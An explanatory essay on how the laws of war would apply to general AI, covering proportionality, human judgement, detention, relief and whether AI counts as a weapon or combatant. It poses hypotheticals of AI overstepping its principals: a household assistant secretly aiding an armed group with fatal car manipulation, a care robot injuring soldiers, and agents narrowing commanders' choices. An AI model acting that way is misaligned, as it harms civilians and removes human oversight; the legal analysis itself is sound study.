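# General AI in Armed Conflict: How the Law Would Need to Respond, and Whether to Prepare Early

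## Which laws govern war, and what would general AI change?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. No state or armed group is known to fight with one yet. Its use in war would fall under international law, which already regulates armed conflict in detail through treaties and customs that developed when only people could choose a target, weigh civilian deaths or advise a general. Lawyers therefore have to decide which rules would still work and which would need changing, and whether to do that work while nobody knows when general AI will arrive.

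### Two bodies of law

The law on the resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, determines whether a state may use force. Its main source is the UN Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, with exceptions for self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or *jus in bello*, limits how the parties fight once a conflict is under way and protects the people caught up in it.

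The two operate independently. A country that invades its neighbour breaks the Charter even if it hits only military targets, and a country lawfully defending itself still commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs a crowded market. *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello*, a short guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives a largely practical reason for this separation. Each side in a war tends to claim to be the victim of aggression. If humanitarian protection depended on who was right, the dispute over blame would block it, and the wounded and prisoners on both sides would suffer.

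IHL has three main sources. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians, mostly once they are in an enemy's hands. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains the most detailed rules on attacks. Custom consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them to, and it binds even states that never joined the treaty. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, but it accepts the core targeting principles as custom, so its duties are close to the Protocol's in substance, as *Bridge Day and the Law of War* (2026) explains. Custom also applies the rules on attacks to civil wars. The ICRC's online casebook describes those rules as very similar in wars between states and wars that involve armed groups, whereas the rules on captured people differ substantially.

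Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a legal paper from Harvard Law School, found no rule of international law that expressly concerns the use of AI in war. They also note that the vast majority of the world's more than 120 armed conflicts do not involve AI. General rules still apply to military AI. A paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) lists the ban on force, the right of self-defence, IHL and human rights law among them.

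### An attack on a bridge

Suppose two states, A and B, are at war, and A's army wants to destroy a road bridge behind B's front line. B's trucks carry ammunition across the bridge at night, and villagers use it during the day to reach a market and a clinic. A must meet three duties before it may strike.

The first duty is distinction, which requires A to direct attacks only at military targets. Under Additional Protocol I, an object such as the bridge is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to B's military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction must offer A a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The bridge probably meets the first condition through its use by the ammunition trucks. Its location could be enough even on a quiet night, if losing the bridge would cut off B's troops.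 "Purpose" means B's intended future use, and A needs reliable evidence of that intention, not just a hunch that B might one day send tanks across.

The villagers' traffic does not matter at this stage, because the extent of civilian use has no bearing on whether an object qualifies as a military objective, according to Just Security's 2026 primer *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. But the status applies only to this bridge. A cannot declare B's whole road network a military objective and then attack it piece by piece, and if B moves its convoys elsewhere for good, the bridge becomes civilian again. States also disagree about how far the definition extends. If the bridge carried only oil for export, the United States would count it as a possible target, because the revenue sustains B's war effort. Just Security reports that most states and commentators reject that reading,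 arguing that almost any productive business could then become a target.

Under the rule of proportionality, A must not attack even a military objective if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage A anticipates. Someone on A's side must therefore estimate how many villagers will be on or near the bridge and what A gains by cutting the road. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Ten civilian deaths might be excessive if B's engineers can replace the bridge by morning, but might not be if its loss would strand a division.

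Even an attack that passes the other tests requires precautions. A must take feasible steps to spare civilians: check that the trucks really carry ammunition, choose a weapon and an hour that reduce the harm, warn people where circumstances permit, and call off the strike if the facts change. Here that probably means striking at night with a weapon just large enough to bring down one span. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guides to IHL, notes that the neighbouring article of the Protocol also requires B, the defender, to take precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

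The law judges A on what its commanders could reasonably expect beforehand. The attack may still have been lawful if a bus that nobody could have foreseen drives onto the bridge as the missile lands, while A may have broken the law by firing without checking anything, even if it happens to kill no one. As the ICRC notes, this makes violations hard to establish, since an outsider would need to know both sides' military plans, which neither has to publish. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends heavily on the quality of a judgement that someone makes in advance, usually on incomplete information. Some armed forces already use AI to inform that judgement, and a general AI might be able to make it.

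### Autonomous weapons, decision support and general AI

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, usually defined as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) traces this definition to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and many campaigners, and shows that it covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades. In 2026, during the UN talks on such weapons, a group of government experts agreed a similar definition for lethal systems only. Lundgren and Wood find that definition too broad as well, because a system built to hit only objects can still kill, for example when debris from its target falls on an inhabited area.

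On the standard view, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the point at which human involvement ends. The machine's intelligence does not matter, so even a mine, which has none, can qualify. Britain's defence ministry once used a much more demanding definition, reserving the term "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". That definition is far closer to general AI, and it allowed Britain to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

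A decision-support tool leaves the choice to a person. Lewis and Sweeney report that such tools are the most common form of AI in targeting. Their examples include software that helps to nominate targets and programs that simulate different courses of action. They also report interest in algorithms that predict which people are dangerous enough to detain. Decision-support tools have humanitarian uses too. The Danish Refugee Council, for example, has tested a model that forecasts, one to three years ahead, how many people will be displaced. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) describes AI as already embedded in intelligence gathering, targeting and logistics across militaries worldwide.

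General AI can do a broader range of tasks than an autonomous weapon or a decision-support tool. In the bridge example, an autonomous weapon might be a drone that A releases over the road to find and hit ammunition trucks, and a decision-support tool might rank B's six bridges by military traffic. A general AI could take the order "stop ammunition reaching the front by Friday" and plan how to carry it out. It might compare attacking the bridges with attacking a fuel depot and launching a cyberattack on the railway, draft the legal assessment, prepare the orders, monitor the results and revise the plan. The AI and its weapons together are an autonomous weapon system if A lets it fire them by itself, but the AI is a decision-support tool with a very broad remit if A lets it only advise. The terms therefore overlap, and a system can be a general AI however much control its users have given it.

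Definitions of general AI differ on whether it includes autonomy. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes it as human-level capability across a broad range of cognitive skills. He adds that such a system would by definition have at least human-level autonomy if someone merely gave it access to a command line on its own servers. It is safer for a lawyer to separate capability from autonomy, because capability is a fact about the system, while a state grants, withholds or fails to secure the authority to act.

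### Four differences that matter for law

The first difference is that nobody fixes a general AI's tasks in advance. Engineers can test a missile interceptor against the job it was designed for. A general AI receives its task in ordinary language, perhaps years after its makers finished it, and has to interpret what the user meant. For example, "stop the ammunition" could mean destroying a bridge or bribing a quartermaster.

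It can also plan and act over long periods. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), a paper on military agents built from large language models, highlights their initiative, interpretation, goal-directed behaviour and a memory that changes as the system works. These features make the agents attractive to armed forces, but the paper argues that they also displace human involvement, though it does not rule out agents that remain compatible with human control. In the bridge example, the system might make hundreds of small choices over a three-week operation about which sources to trust and which options to drop. By the time a commander is asked to approve the strike, the system may have already discarded the alternatives, so the commander would be deciding much less than it appears.

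Third, a general AI could do legal and command reasoning as well as targeting. Most existing tools supply inputs to the legal tests, such as the number of trucks on the road. A general AI could apply the tests themselves, assessing whether ten deaths would be excessive and whether to follow the American or the majority view of revenue-producing targets. One system could then choose the target, write the legal opinion approving it and draft the order, work that an armed force might otherwise divide among several people who can disagree with one another. The effects would also reach beyond attacks. Lewis and Sweeney name detention, humanitarian services and legal advice as other areas where AI in war matters.

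The last difference is that civilians may depend on the same system as the army. Private companies build the most advanced AI, as Bengio observes, and unlike a tank, the same model can serve a clinic, a bank and a military headquarters. It resembles the bridge used by both villagers and ammunition trucks, except that the civilians who depend on the model may live on several continents and not know that an army uses it.

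This list omits speed because narrower systems already provide much of it. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a political scientist's assessment of what AGI would do for the country that had it, Weisiger (2025) separates smarter decisions from faster ones and expects many of the benefits of speed well before AGI. Weisiger also doubts that either advantage would be decisive, because opponents learn to be unpredictable, well-prepared defences remain hard to break, and clever plans can't remove an enemy's nuclear weapons. The legal questions remain even if this is right, since a system that wins no wars can still strike the wrong bridge. Weisiger adds that an early military AGI could outperform people on average and still have blind spots that an enemy finds and exploits. This makes the legal questions more pressing, because IHL applies to each attack separately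 and a good average is no defence for a strike that someone should have called off.

### How much of this exists at the end of 2026

The best-known measure of how long AI systems can work by themselves comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also completed, and scores each task's difficulty by how long those people took. On its original "time horizon" plot, the length of task that the leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found some abilities still improving exponentially. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*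 (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Models do less well on tasks where the answer cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Training partly explains these results, because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Proportionality has both problems, since "excessive" has no agreed measure and the facts of an attack often stay secret for years. This is some reason to expect models to be better at planning a strike than at judging whether it is lawful, but the evidence is limited because METR chose those judgement tasks for their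 relevance to AI research, not to war.

Benchmarks may also overstate what the models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The criticism applies more to the projections than to METR's measurements, but it matters for war, where conditions are messier than in an office and an enemy is trying to make them worse.

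Two of the four differences are already visible. General-purpose models take on tasks that their makers never specified, and armed forces are exploring agents built on the same kind of language model that civilians use. Long-range planning is partly here. Models can complete increasingly long tasks when a computer can check the result, but a military campaign can last for months and its result cannot be checked that way. Legal and command reasoning is the most hypothetical. A current model can draft a proportionality assessment of the strike on the bridge, but there is little evidence yet that its judgement of what is excessive would match that of an experienced commander or military lawyer.

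## Does existing law already cover general AI, or does it assume a human mind?

Most governments think existing law already covers military AI. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), Resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle, from before design work begins to decommissioning. Assembly resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but such a lopsided vote is good evidence of what governments think the law is.

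The resolution is based on the idea that international law is technologically neutral. As the lawyer Antonio Coco explains in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), the law applies no matter what tools a state uses, so distinction, proportionality and precautions govern an attack whether a person or an AI system carries it out. If the law did not cover each new technology until states agreed on rules for it, the army that innovated fastest would face the fewest limits.

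### What neutrality settles

Because the law is neutral about technology, State A cannot excuse an unlawful strike on State B's bridge by arguing that no treaty mentions general AI, and B cannot claim that A broke the law merely by using AI. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), which collects governments' views, includes the observation that international law does not categorically prohibit AI capabilities.

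Neutrality settles much less about how the law applies. The resolution covers "matters governed by" international law but does not specify which matters those are, and the UN Secretary-General concluded that important questions remain open. The resolution also leaves out AI in the civilian domain. A company might finish a general AI model for civilian customers years before an army adopts it, which makes it unclear whether the model's design and training are part of the military life cycle.

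The larger difficulty is that the law's technological neutrality concerns tools that people use. When armies moved from unguided bombs to guided missiles, a commander still had to decide whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. A general AI could take over that decision. The proportionality rule would still govern the strike, but that does not settle whether a machine may apply it.

### Only people can perform a state's duties

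Lewis and Sweeney argue that IHL already assumes a human mind. They base this on two premises, qualify both with "arguably", and present them as a description of existing law, not as a new policy.

Lewis and Sweeney's first premise is that only human beings can "administer the performance" of a state's IHL duties, meaning take charge of ensuring that the state fulfils them. This is mainly because a state has no body or mind of its own, so it gives certain people legal authority to act for it. The standard UN commentary on state responsibility holds that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or group. Lewis and Sweeney know of no rule in the law of armed conflict that lets a state give this authority to a machine. If A left the proportionality assessment entirely to a general AI, with no authorised person in charge, A would therefore have failed to perform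 its duty, even if the AI reached the same answer as a good commander. They add that without a human link, the AI's conduct might not be attributable to A, which would leave a gap in accountability.

They also draw on government statements. The US military's law-of-war manual states that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". Ten states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, wrote in 2024 that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Russia places responsibility on the official who gives an autonomous weapon its mission. Lewis and Sweeney found no state that expressly claims a machine can perform its IHL duties. Outside the law of war, they found that corporations, rivers and, in one Argentine case, a puma have some form of legal status, but they found no legal system that gives it to AI.

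This evidence is strong on who owes the legal duties but weaker on whether a human must make the judgements those duties require. The US manual's statement that persons must comply rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not mean that a person may never adopt a machine's judgement. The historical argument has a similar weakness. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions assumed human decision-makers because there were no others, which does not necessarily mean that they required them. Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge that the old presumption may no longer hold and that the silence of states does not amount to agreement with them. They respond that the existing position arguably stands until states deliberately change it.

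### The people in charge must exercise cognitive agency

The second premise is that the humans who perform these duties must exercise what Lewis and Sweeney call cognitive agency, a "conscientious and intentional operation of mind" through which they carry out the mental tasks the duties demand. It is conscientious if the person knows what the obligation is, and intentional if they set out to fulfil it in good faith. The person must also ensure that somebody or something performs each mental task to a sufficient standard.

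The reason for this premise is that every IHL duty involves mental tasks. A commander must form some view of what would be excessive to refrain from excessive attacks, and must know that the rule exists to do so in good faith. Additional Protocol I offers some support, since its article on precautions addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and Lewis and Sweeney read this as giving the task to particular people. The ICRC similarly wrote in its submission to the UN Secretary-General that IHL requires individuals to make legal determinations, although machines may carry out certain technical tasks.

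Cognitive agency differs from the guilty mind that a court looks for in a war crimes trial. A commander who approves a strike without thinking about civilians may lack cognitive agency without having the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. Cognitive agency also differs from thinking in general. A villager in B deciding whether to flee may think very hard, but is not performing any state's legal duty.

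On this view A's commander cannot simply "rubber stamp" the AI's recommendation. But Lewis and Sweeney do not say how much a commander may rely on AI, and they accept that in some situations a commander arguably ought to use it. They also concede that cognitive agency is not a recognised legal term, that legal doctrine does not expressly require it, and that many languages may lack an exact word for "agency". They deduce the premise from how the law is supposed to work, so a government that disagrees can reject it without contradicting any treaty's wording.

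### The eight mental tasks in a proportionality assessment

Lewis and Sweeney divide the proportionality rule into eight mental tasks but leave states to decide which ones AI may perform. If A's commander has a general AI available for the strike on the bridge, their approach suggests the following answers.

1. Learning which civilians are likely to be near the bridge. The commander may probably rely on AI that A has validated for this purpose. If the system gives a fuller picture than A's analysts can, the duty to take feasible precautions is a reason to use it.
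2. Learning which civilian objects are nearby. The same applies, but the ICRC warns that data can lose its value quickly once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. The clinic on the AI's map may have moved.
3. Assessing the military advantage. AI can count trucks and estimate how long repairs would take. What the delay is worth depends on A's plan for the campaign, so a commander who has no view of what the strike is for has nothing to weigh against the villagers' lives.
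4. Deciding whether the information is good enough. Some military manuals demand the "best possible" intelligence. AI can list the gaps, but the commander needs some independent reason to trust it, such as test results or a second source. Otherwise the AI is vouching for itself.
5. Forecasting the civilian harm. This is the easiest task to hand over, because armed forces already use computers for it. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, describes a common method of collateral damage estimation that draws on past data and modelling to estimate how many civilians an attack may injure or kill.
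6. Judging how much harm would be excessive. This is a value judgement, and Lewis and Sweeney treat it as part of cognitive agency. The commander could ask the AI for arguments and comparable cases, but would have to reach a view personally.
7. Comparing the expected harm with the advantage. The comparison would be mechanical if the commander had already fixed a limit. In practice people usually decide what is excessive by looking at the particular case, so this task is hard to separate from the value judgement.
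8. Refraining from an excessive attack. A could let the AI block a strike, since a mistaken block costs A an opportunity but does not breach the proportionality rule. Letting it launch one is different, because a mistake could kill people unlawfully.

A general AI could do all eight and hand the commander a finished assessment, which the commander would then be likely to rubber-stamp. The ICRC points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and says it is especially strong under pressure. General AI might help in one respect, since a commander could question it in ordinary language and ask what would change its answer. But a fluent explanation can also make a weak assessment more convincing, and the commander may have only minutes to judge whether the assessment is sound.

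### Detention and relief

IHL also requires judgement when a state detains people or handles relief. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Lewis and Sweeney list the mental tasks involved, including defining a threat to security, working out whether the person is a spy or saboteur, deciding whether internment is really necessary, and reconsidering that decision at least twice a year. They also cite reports that Israel has used algorithms to search social media for likely attackers and has relied on the results in detention decisions.

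Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, argue that each internment decision must concern the individual and that the internee must be able to challenge it. That is difficult if the internee doesn't know the reasons for the decision. An opaque AI system may leave even the detaining officials unsure why it flagged someone, and they may withhold what they do know on grounds of military secrecy. Hackett and Comninos conclude that a system that cannot give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with IHL. A general AI could write plausible reasons for any decision, so the test would have to be whether those reasons actually explain the decision.

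They also question whether AI would be more impartial than a guard or an intelligence officer, since a system can copy and amplify the bias in its training data. A tool built for ordinary criminal justice may also fail in a war, where the population and the legal tests are different. As one safeguard, they suggest running a system alongside real detention operations without showing its output to the decision-makers, and having experts assess it afterwards. Such testing is more practical in detention than in a fast-moving battle. Detention also leaves more time for a human to decide, which weakens the military argument for handing the judgement to AI.

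In relief work, the role a state gives to AI affects how much human judgement remains. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, apply the cognitive-agency approach to two imagined cases. In one, a liaison officer uses a model that forecasts food shortages and suggests routes for aid convoys. The officer could treat its output as background information, as a recommendation to follow unless something looks wrong, or as the decision itself. The officer exercises less judgement with each step, even though the software is the same.

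In the other case, officials use facial recognition at aid sites to stop people from collecting rations twice. The system marks each person as a match, a non-match or uncertain. IHL forbids discrimination in relief, but the system may make more errors with some groups than with others or rely on an incomplete register. An official who turns away every non-match leaves the decision about who gets food to the system, while one who checks non-matches by other means can still exercise cognitive agency. Lewis and Wiheba do not conclude that either system would be lawful or unlawful in general, and they note that there are few public examples so far of states relying heavily on AI for relief.

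### If the machine judged better than people

Insisting on human judgement could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that A's commanders, using their own judgement, would kill forty civilians across a hundred strikes, but would kill twenty-five and achieve the same military results if they followed a general AI's advice. A rule that keeps the decision with the commanders would then lead to fifteen more civilian deaths. IHL exists largely to protect civilians, so a reading of it that leads to more of them dying appears to defeat its purpose. Governments already accept part of this reasoning, since Resolution 79/239 lists better compliance with IHL among the possible benefits of military AI.

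Alan Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer and lawyer, gave some support to this objection in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019). He accepts that judging whether a use of force is lawful is a human task, but he also argues that lawyers should care more about a weapon's effects than about the process that produced them. If he is right, rejecting the process with the best effects seems odd.

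Lewis and Sweeney reply that the objection confuses carrying out a mental task with taking responsibility for a legal duty. A commander can use the AI's casualty forecast and still perform the duty personally. This answers much of the objection, because A can still save however many of the fifteen lives depend on better forecasting. A commander who ignored a forecast known to be more reliable would have trouble showing that A had taken all feasible precautions.

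It does not answer the whole objection, because commanders will sometimes overrule the AI. If they usually do worse when they overrule it, letting them do so will lead to more deaths. If A trains them never to overrule it, their approval becomes a formality. Whether overruling the AI is a mistake depends on what the commander disagrees with. Events can show that a forecast of six deaths was wrong, but they cannot show in the same way that six deaths were too many for that bridge.

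Many lawyers therefore hold that proportionality has no measurable right answer, at least at its last step. Vestner reports a common explanation that the rule has no formula because civilian lives and military advantage share no unit. The US manual likewise says that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". Experts gathered by the ICRC in 2016 to clarify the rule made little progress on what counts as excessive. An AI cannot be more accurate than a commander on a question that has no agreed measure of accuracy. The fifteen lives are a real gain, but they do not show that the AI was better at judging what is excessive. It might have forecast better or set a stricter limit, and a human commander could do the same.

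Most military leaders would agree, however, that an army may not bomb an orphanage to kill one soldier on its roof, and that a ban on every attack that might kill a civilian would guarantee defeat. Schuller argues that disagreement about where the line falls between those extremes does not prove that there can be no objective standard. Courts already ask what a reasonable commander or a reasonably well-informed person would have done, which gives an AI a standard to meet. The AI could at least be tested on the clear cases, and a system that reliably identified them would be a valuable check on a tired or vengeful commander.

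For the cases in between, a machine's judgement still depends on values that people choose. Vestner describes a computer model of proportionality that gives numerical weights to civilian harm and military advantage and then compares them. Somebody has to choose those weights, and may do so years before the strike and without ever seeing the bridge. Vestner expects AI to push other vague rules towards numbers too. For example, the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and an army might have to tell its system that 80% certainty is enough to remove the doubt.

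Setting such limits in advance gives officials a written number to debate, whereas a commander's instinct is hard to inspect. But Switzerland warned the UN Secretary-General that developers could build an overly permissive reading of the law into a system, and that armies would then apply it on a large scale. A hundred commanders are likely to err in different directions, but a hundred copies of one model may all make the same error. This problem is harder to detect in general AI. Engineers can read the weights in a purpose-built proportionality model, while a general AI may acquire a standard for what is excessive through training, without anyone in A's government having chosen it.

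Some people oppose machine judgement however accurate it is. The Secretary-General, for example, calls machines with the power and discretion to kill "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". People who hold this view must still accept that a villager whom the better system would have spared has a serious complaint against their view. The argument that machines perform better therefore succeeds against a rule that people must do the forecasting themselves, but it is much weaker against a rule that a person must decide how many deaths are too many.

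### What the law says now and what it should say

Existing law clearly places IHL duties on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not on machines. It less clearly requires a person to make every value judgement. The European Union told the Secretary-General that humans must always retain judgement and control over the use of force. Switzerland said that AI should not replace legal and ethical judgement. Britain said that "context-appropriate human involvement" is necessary to satisfy its policies, ethical principles and IHL obligations, and that its form will vary with the system and how it is used. Other states consider terms such as "meaningful human control" too poorly defined, and the report records a fear that this term could unduly restrict military AI.

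These statements show wide support for human judgement, but they mix law with policy and ethics, and they differ on how much judgement is enough. Lewis and Sweeney's second premise is therefore best treated as a plausible reading of the law, but one that states have not settled. A rule that gave commanders a minimum time to review the AI's assessment, or reserved certain tasks for people, would go beyond what states have clearly accepted.

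The argument about better-than-human judgement mainly concerns what the law should say, which is a separate question from what it says now. A government could support both human control of value judgements and a requirement to use AI forecasting wherever it saves lives. It could also decide that a system with a good enough record should make the whole assessment, but it would then have to explain who chose the system's values and why that person's choice should bind a commander who can see the bridge.

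States can narrow the uncertainty without writing new law by publishing how they interpret their existing duties, as Lewis and Sweeney urge. These interpretations might range from allowing no AI in a given task to allowing extensive reliance on it under certain conditions. Staying silent is risky because the law can also change through practice, and Vestner argues that military AI is already changing the law of targeting. If armies begin to define "excessive" by a number in their software and other governments do not object, it will be harder to argue that the law still requires a person to decide.

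## Would a general AI system be a weapon, a combatant or something else?

IHL places its duties on states and people, but the system that plans A's attack on the bridge still needs a legal status. That status determines whether B may destroy the system, what B may do with it after capturing it, and whether it could have a fighter's rights. IHL roughly divides everything in a war into persons and objects. Persons are mainly combatants or civilians, and objects are military objectives or civilian objects.

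### Weapon, means or method of warfare

Additional Protocol I uses the phrase "weapon, means or method of warfare" without defining it. Lawyers usually take a weapon to be something that injures or damages. "Means" includes weapons and the equipment that makes them work, and a "method" is a way of fighting, such as a siege. A weapon's physical form matters little. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controlling the weaponisation of AI, code can be a weapon, and a commercial system can become one through use.

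The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats autonomous weapon systems as weapons but leaves decision-support tools out of its analysis. A's general AI is therefore part of a weapon if it can launch the drones that hit the bridge. If it only recommends targets, it may still be a means of warfare, because the attack depends on its output. If it schedules leave for A's clerks, it is neither. The same model can do all three jobs, so the classification has to apply to each use of the model. The classification also affects whether A must review the system before using it.

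The system is an object whichever label applies. B may attack it if it meets the two-part test for a military objective, as A's weapons and planning systems normally would. It has no immunity and no prisoner-of-war rights, so B may seize it, study it and use it against A. Destroying it may achieve less than destroying a tank, since A can run other copies, including in buildings that civilians also use.

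### Member of the armed forces and combatant

In a war between states, members of the armed forces other than medics and chaplains are combatants, which means they have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. Additional Protocol I defines the armed forces as organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to the state, with a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. The enemy may attack combatants at almost any time, even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. In return, no court may punish them for lawful acts of war, and they become prisoners of war on capture.

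A general AI could pass part of this test, since it could take orders from a commander and might know the law better than most recruits. But the Third Geneva Convention reserves prisoner-of-war status for "persons". *The Attributability of Combatant Status to Military AI Technologies* (2023) argues from the legal concepts of armed forces and prisoners of war that combatant status does not suit even the most intelligent and independent military AI. The argument does not depend on machines behaving differently from soldiers, so greater capability would not undermine it.

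Discipline is also hard to apply to a machine. Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, points out that the law controls weapons through their design, but combatants through training and the threat of punishment. Nobody knows whether the prospect of being retrained or deleted would deter a model as the threat of prison deters a soldier.

Crootof also shows that the choice of category can determine whether a system is lawful. A weapon is lawful if people can use it in a way that spares civilians, whereas a combatant must personally tell soldiers from civilians. In 2018 autonomous weapons could pass the first test but not the second, so the same machine was lawful as a weapon but unlawful as a combatant. A general AI might pass both, which would remove that conflict, but punishing it would still not work. Crootof considered child soldiers and animals as comparisons,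 since both act independently and cannot bear criminal responsibility for war crimes. Neither helps much, because the law bans child soldiers to protect the children and has almost no rules about animals.

Grimal and Pollard (2020) make the fullest attempt to apply the categories to AI in *"Embodied AI" and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*. They consider what prisoner-of-war status would mean for a captured machine. A captor may not mutilate prisoners or experiment on them, and must send them home once active hostilities end. If these protections applied to A's captured AI, B might have no right to reverse-engineer it, and reprogramming it to change sides could even be a war crime. Grimal and Pollard see a possible benefit in slowing the spread of autonomous technology. But such a rule would also stop B from examining the system to find out why it bombed a clinic.

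The student note *Is Johnny Five Alive or Did It Short Circuit?* (Gevers, 2015) argues that a true "strong AI" should be liable for its conduct in war as a human would be. Gevers uses the term for a machine with a mind that can think and imagine. But a system could qualify as general AI without anyone knowing whether it has such a mind.

### Civilian status and direct participation in hostilities

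Additional Protocol I defines a civilian as any person who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups. It likewise defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. Under the present wording, a household robot in B is therefore a civilian object, and it would not become a civilian even if it behaved exactly like a human.

A party to the conflict may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only for as long as they do so. The Protocol does not explain what counts. The ICRC brought together 40 to 50 experts at a series of meetings between 2003 and 2008 and, when they could not agree, published its own non-binding guidance in 2009. Under that guidance, an act must meet three tests:

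1. Threshold of harm. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
2. Direct causation. The act must bring about the harm in one causal step, or be an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does so.
3. Belligerent nexus. The purpose of the act must be to support one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

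A villager who blows up A's trucks to help B meets all three tests, but a looter who shoots a soldier to escape with stolen goods fails the third. Villagers who participate do not become combatants, so A may attack them while they participate and may prosecute them if it captures them.

Michael Schmitt and William Boothby, who attended the meetings as experts, consider the guidance too narrow. They would count acts that strengthen one side as well as acts that harm the other, and would accept an integral contribution even if it is several steps from the harm. They also reject the guidance's presumption that a civilian whose participation is in doubt keeps protection.

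Grimal and Pollard fear that these rules could protect a dangerous robot better than a human. An object cannot take a direct part in hostilities, so the robot keeps its protection unless it qualifies as a military objective. They propose a "but for" test inspired by Alan Turing's imitation game. If a robot's behaviour would be indistinguishable from a person's but for its visibly non-human body, soldiers should apply the tests for direct participation to it as if it were a civilian.

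They apply this to four imagined cases. Malicious code and a driverless truck carrying military supplies fail the "but for" test and remain tools. The third case is a care robot that carries its patient out of a damaged house, judges that approaching soldiers threaten the patient, and injures several of them. The robot passes the "but for" test, but the ICRC's guidance is unclear on whether it participated in hostilities, because it was not trying to help either side. On the wider view, the soldiers could attack it.

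In the last case, a household assistant with general AI overhears its owners express sympathy for an armed group. It secretly helps the group by manipulating driverless cars, with fatal results, and diverting weapons shipments. Grimal and Pollard consider this direct participation on either view. Under the ICRC's guidance, however, the assistant would regain protection between acts. Grimal and Pollard would end that protection for any civilian, human or machine, who had participated more than twice.

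### Why general AI should remain an object

Grimal and Pollard would call some machines civilians mainly to make them easier to attack, but armies can achieve that more simply. A robot that attacks soldiers on an enemy's behalf probably becomes a military objective through its use. The care robot is a harder case because it serves neither side. However, a soldier does not have to decide whether a charging guard dog is a civilian before shooting it, and states could adopt a similar rule for dangerous machines.

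Civilian status would also distort proportionality. If fifty household robots near the bridge were civilians, A's commander might have to count their destruction as loss of civilian life, alongside the deaths of villagers. Grimal and Pollard want the law to favour humans whenever the distinction between human and machine is unclear, and treating the robots as objects does this more reliably. Their test would also miss much of general AI, because they limit it to robots that a soldier can see, and a system spread across servers in three countries has no body to observe.

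Classifying the AI as an object also fits the ICRC's view that people must make the legal judgements. If the AI were a combatant, A's commander could more easily present an unlawful strike as a subordinate's crime.

Crootof objects that calling autonomous systems weapons understates their capacity for independent action. Weapons law has few rules for a system that keeps learning after its approval or does something its user never expected. States can add such rules without turning these systems into persons. IHL already protects some objects, such as hospitals and cultural property, more strongly than ordinary buildings, so a state that wanted to protect AI systems from mistreatment would not need to make them combatants.

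### The civilian who gives an AI system a broad goal

If the machine is an object, the tests for direct participation must be applied to the people who use it, and may not cover all of them. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) compares three civilian hackers. The first uses a language model to draft an attack script, then launches the attack. The second runs an AI agent but approves each step. Both participate directly, because a human still makes the decisions that cause the harm. The third uses a multi-agent system, in which a planning agent gives tasks to specialised agents. This hacker instructs it to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy military supplier's network, then leaves it to run. Over the following hours or days, the system chooses the weaknesses, writes the code and decides when to strike.

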